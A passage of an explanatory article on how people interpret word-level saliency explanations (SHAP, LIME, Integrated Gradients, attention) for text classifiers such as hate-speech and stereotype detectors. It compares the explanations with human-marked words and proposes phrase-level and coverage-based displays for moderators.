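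How important a word seems also depends on how its neighbours are coloured. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with sentences from Wikipedia. Sixty-four people saw random colours and 36 saw SHAP scores. With random colours, a moderately coloured word seemed more important after a darker word from the same phrase, as "York" might after a dark "New". It seemed less important beside a darker word from outside the phrase. SHAP scores also produced both kinds of effect, but in a different pattern. Within phrases, the word on the right had more influence.

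When Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bars instead of colours, the effect of word length disappeared, but the effect of rank remained. Bar charts therefore don't stop people from judging small scores against large ones.

### Matching the words that people mark

Another way to test highlights is to compare them with the words that people mark as reasons. In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) trained BERT to recognise gender stereotypes. Three annotators then marked the words that made each of 1,371 correctly classified texts seem stereotypical to them. Jeyaraj and Delany compared these words with the top words from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the model's attention weights.

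Their measure divides the number of words that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. A score of 1 means identical lists:

| Texts and marks | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, words marked by at least two people | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Stereotypes, words marked by all three | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Hate speech | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
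| Positive film reviews | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

SHAP matched the annotators' choices more closely on hate speech, while Integrated Gradients did better on words that all three annotators had marked as stereotypical. On the larger set of stereotype texts, the two methods were almost equal. Jeyaraj and Delany suggest that all four methods did well on hate speech because it contains obvious marker words. Mihaila found Integrated Gradients closer to human marks on hate speech, so SHAP's lead may depend on the data or the settings.

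Surprisingly, the top words from SHAP and Integrated Gradients overlapped by 95% on stereotype texts. Other studies found far more disagreement. For example, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) found mostly weak correlations between methods on DistilBERT.

The most likely explanation is that the lists were very long. Jeyaraj and Delany left out stop words and chose the score cutoff for each method that best matched the annotators' marks. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention all selected more words than LIME did, and the annotators marked the fewest. If nearly every remaining word passed the cutoffs, the lists would be nearly the same. If a text has eight such words and the annotators mark three, highlighting all eight gives a score of 3/8, or 0.375, which is about what the methods achieved. The paper would need to compare the methods with this rule of highlighting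 every remaining word to show that they do better.

Similar checks matter for other tests of agreement with readers. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) warns that position and length can substantially shift an estimate of agreement that doesn't control for them. In its experiments, a simple rule based on word frequency reached half as much agreement with readers as a language model did.

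Even close agreement with people's highlights shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the classifier's reasoning. Suppose a classifier flags "That gay clown ruined the show" mainly because it penalises the word "gay". Most people would mark "clown" as the insult, so an attribution that highlights "clown" would match their marks but hide the bias. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* cites the view that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the worst case. In moderation, such an explanation would make a decision seem justified when the classifier had made it for a bad reason.

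BERT classified about 90% of the hotel reviews correctly, compared with about 60% for people, so it must have used signs that most people miss or misread.

Neely and colleagues recommend that users try several methods and check which one fits human intuition for their purpose, but they didn't test this with participants. This advice seems risky for anyone looking for bias, because an attribution that reveals an unexpected bias may be the one that fits intuition worst. They also note that the same words may have several reasonable rankings. In one film review, the heatmaps from six methods looked fairly similar, although their average rank correlation was only 0.01. Highlights can therefore look alike while the scores behind them differ, as with the two invented classifiers.

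### Between a short list and a full map

Phrases are a compromise between single words and sentences. The second classifier's scores for the comment about free money can be grouped like this:

| Phrase | Score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| "your people" | 1.6 | 32% |
| "always turn up" | 1.1 | 22% |
| "free money" | 1.1 | 22% |
| "Funny how" | 0.7 | 14% |
| "when there is" | 0.5 | 10% |

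The top three phrases, "your people", "always turn up" and "free money", account for 76% of the total, compared with 44% for the top three words, partly because the phrases contain seven words. The seven highest-scoring single words would account for 80%, but the phrases are much easier to understand and come closer to what the comment insinuates. The findings of Jacovi and colleagues on neighbouring words are another reason to try phrases, although their experiment didn't test a display of phrase scores. A phrase's summed score doesn't show whether its words interact, which takes a separate test.

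Software can also choose the number of highlights for each text instead of always showing three or five. One rule is to show the fewest words that hold at least 80% of the total. It would show three words for the first classifier and seven for the second, so a reader could see that the two decisions differ. The peak counts of Kamp and colleagues serve the same purpose. Neely and colleagues note that it is hard to find one rule that works across models, tasks and datasets. They cite an experiment in which a flexible number of words conveyed the reasons for a decision better than a fixed number, but the experiment used a special form of attention, not SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

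The simplest improvement is to state how much a short list leaves out. Under "people", "your" and "money", the display for the second classifier could add "These three words account for 44% of the total score, and nine others account for the rest." If some scores are negative, the shares should be calculated from absolute values. A moderator could then open the full map only when the short list doesn't cover most of the score.
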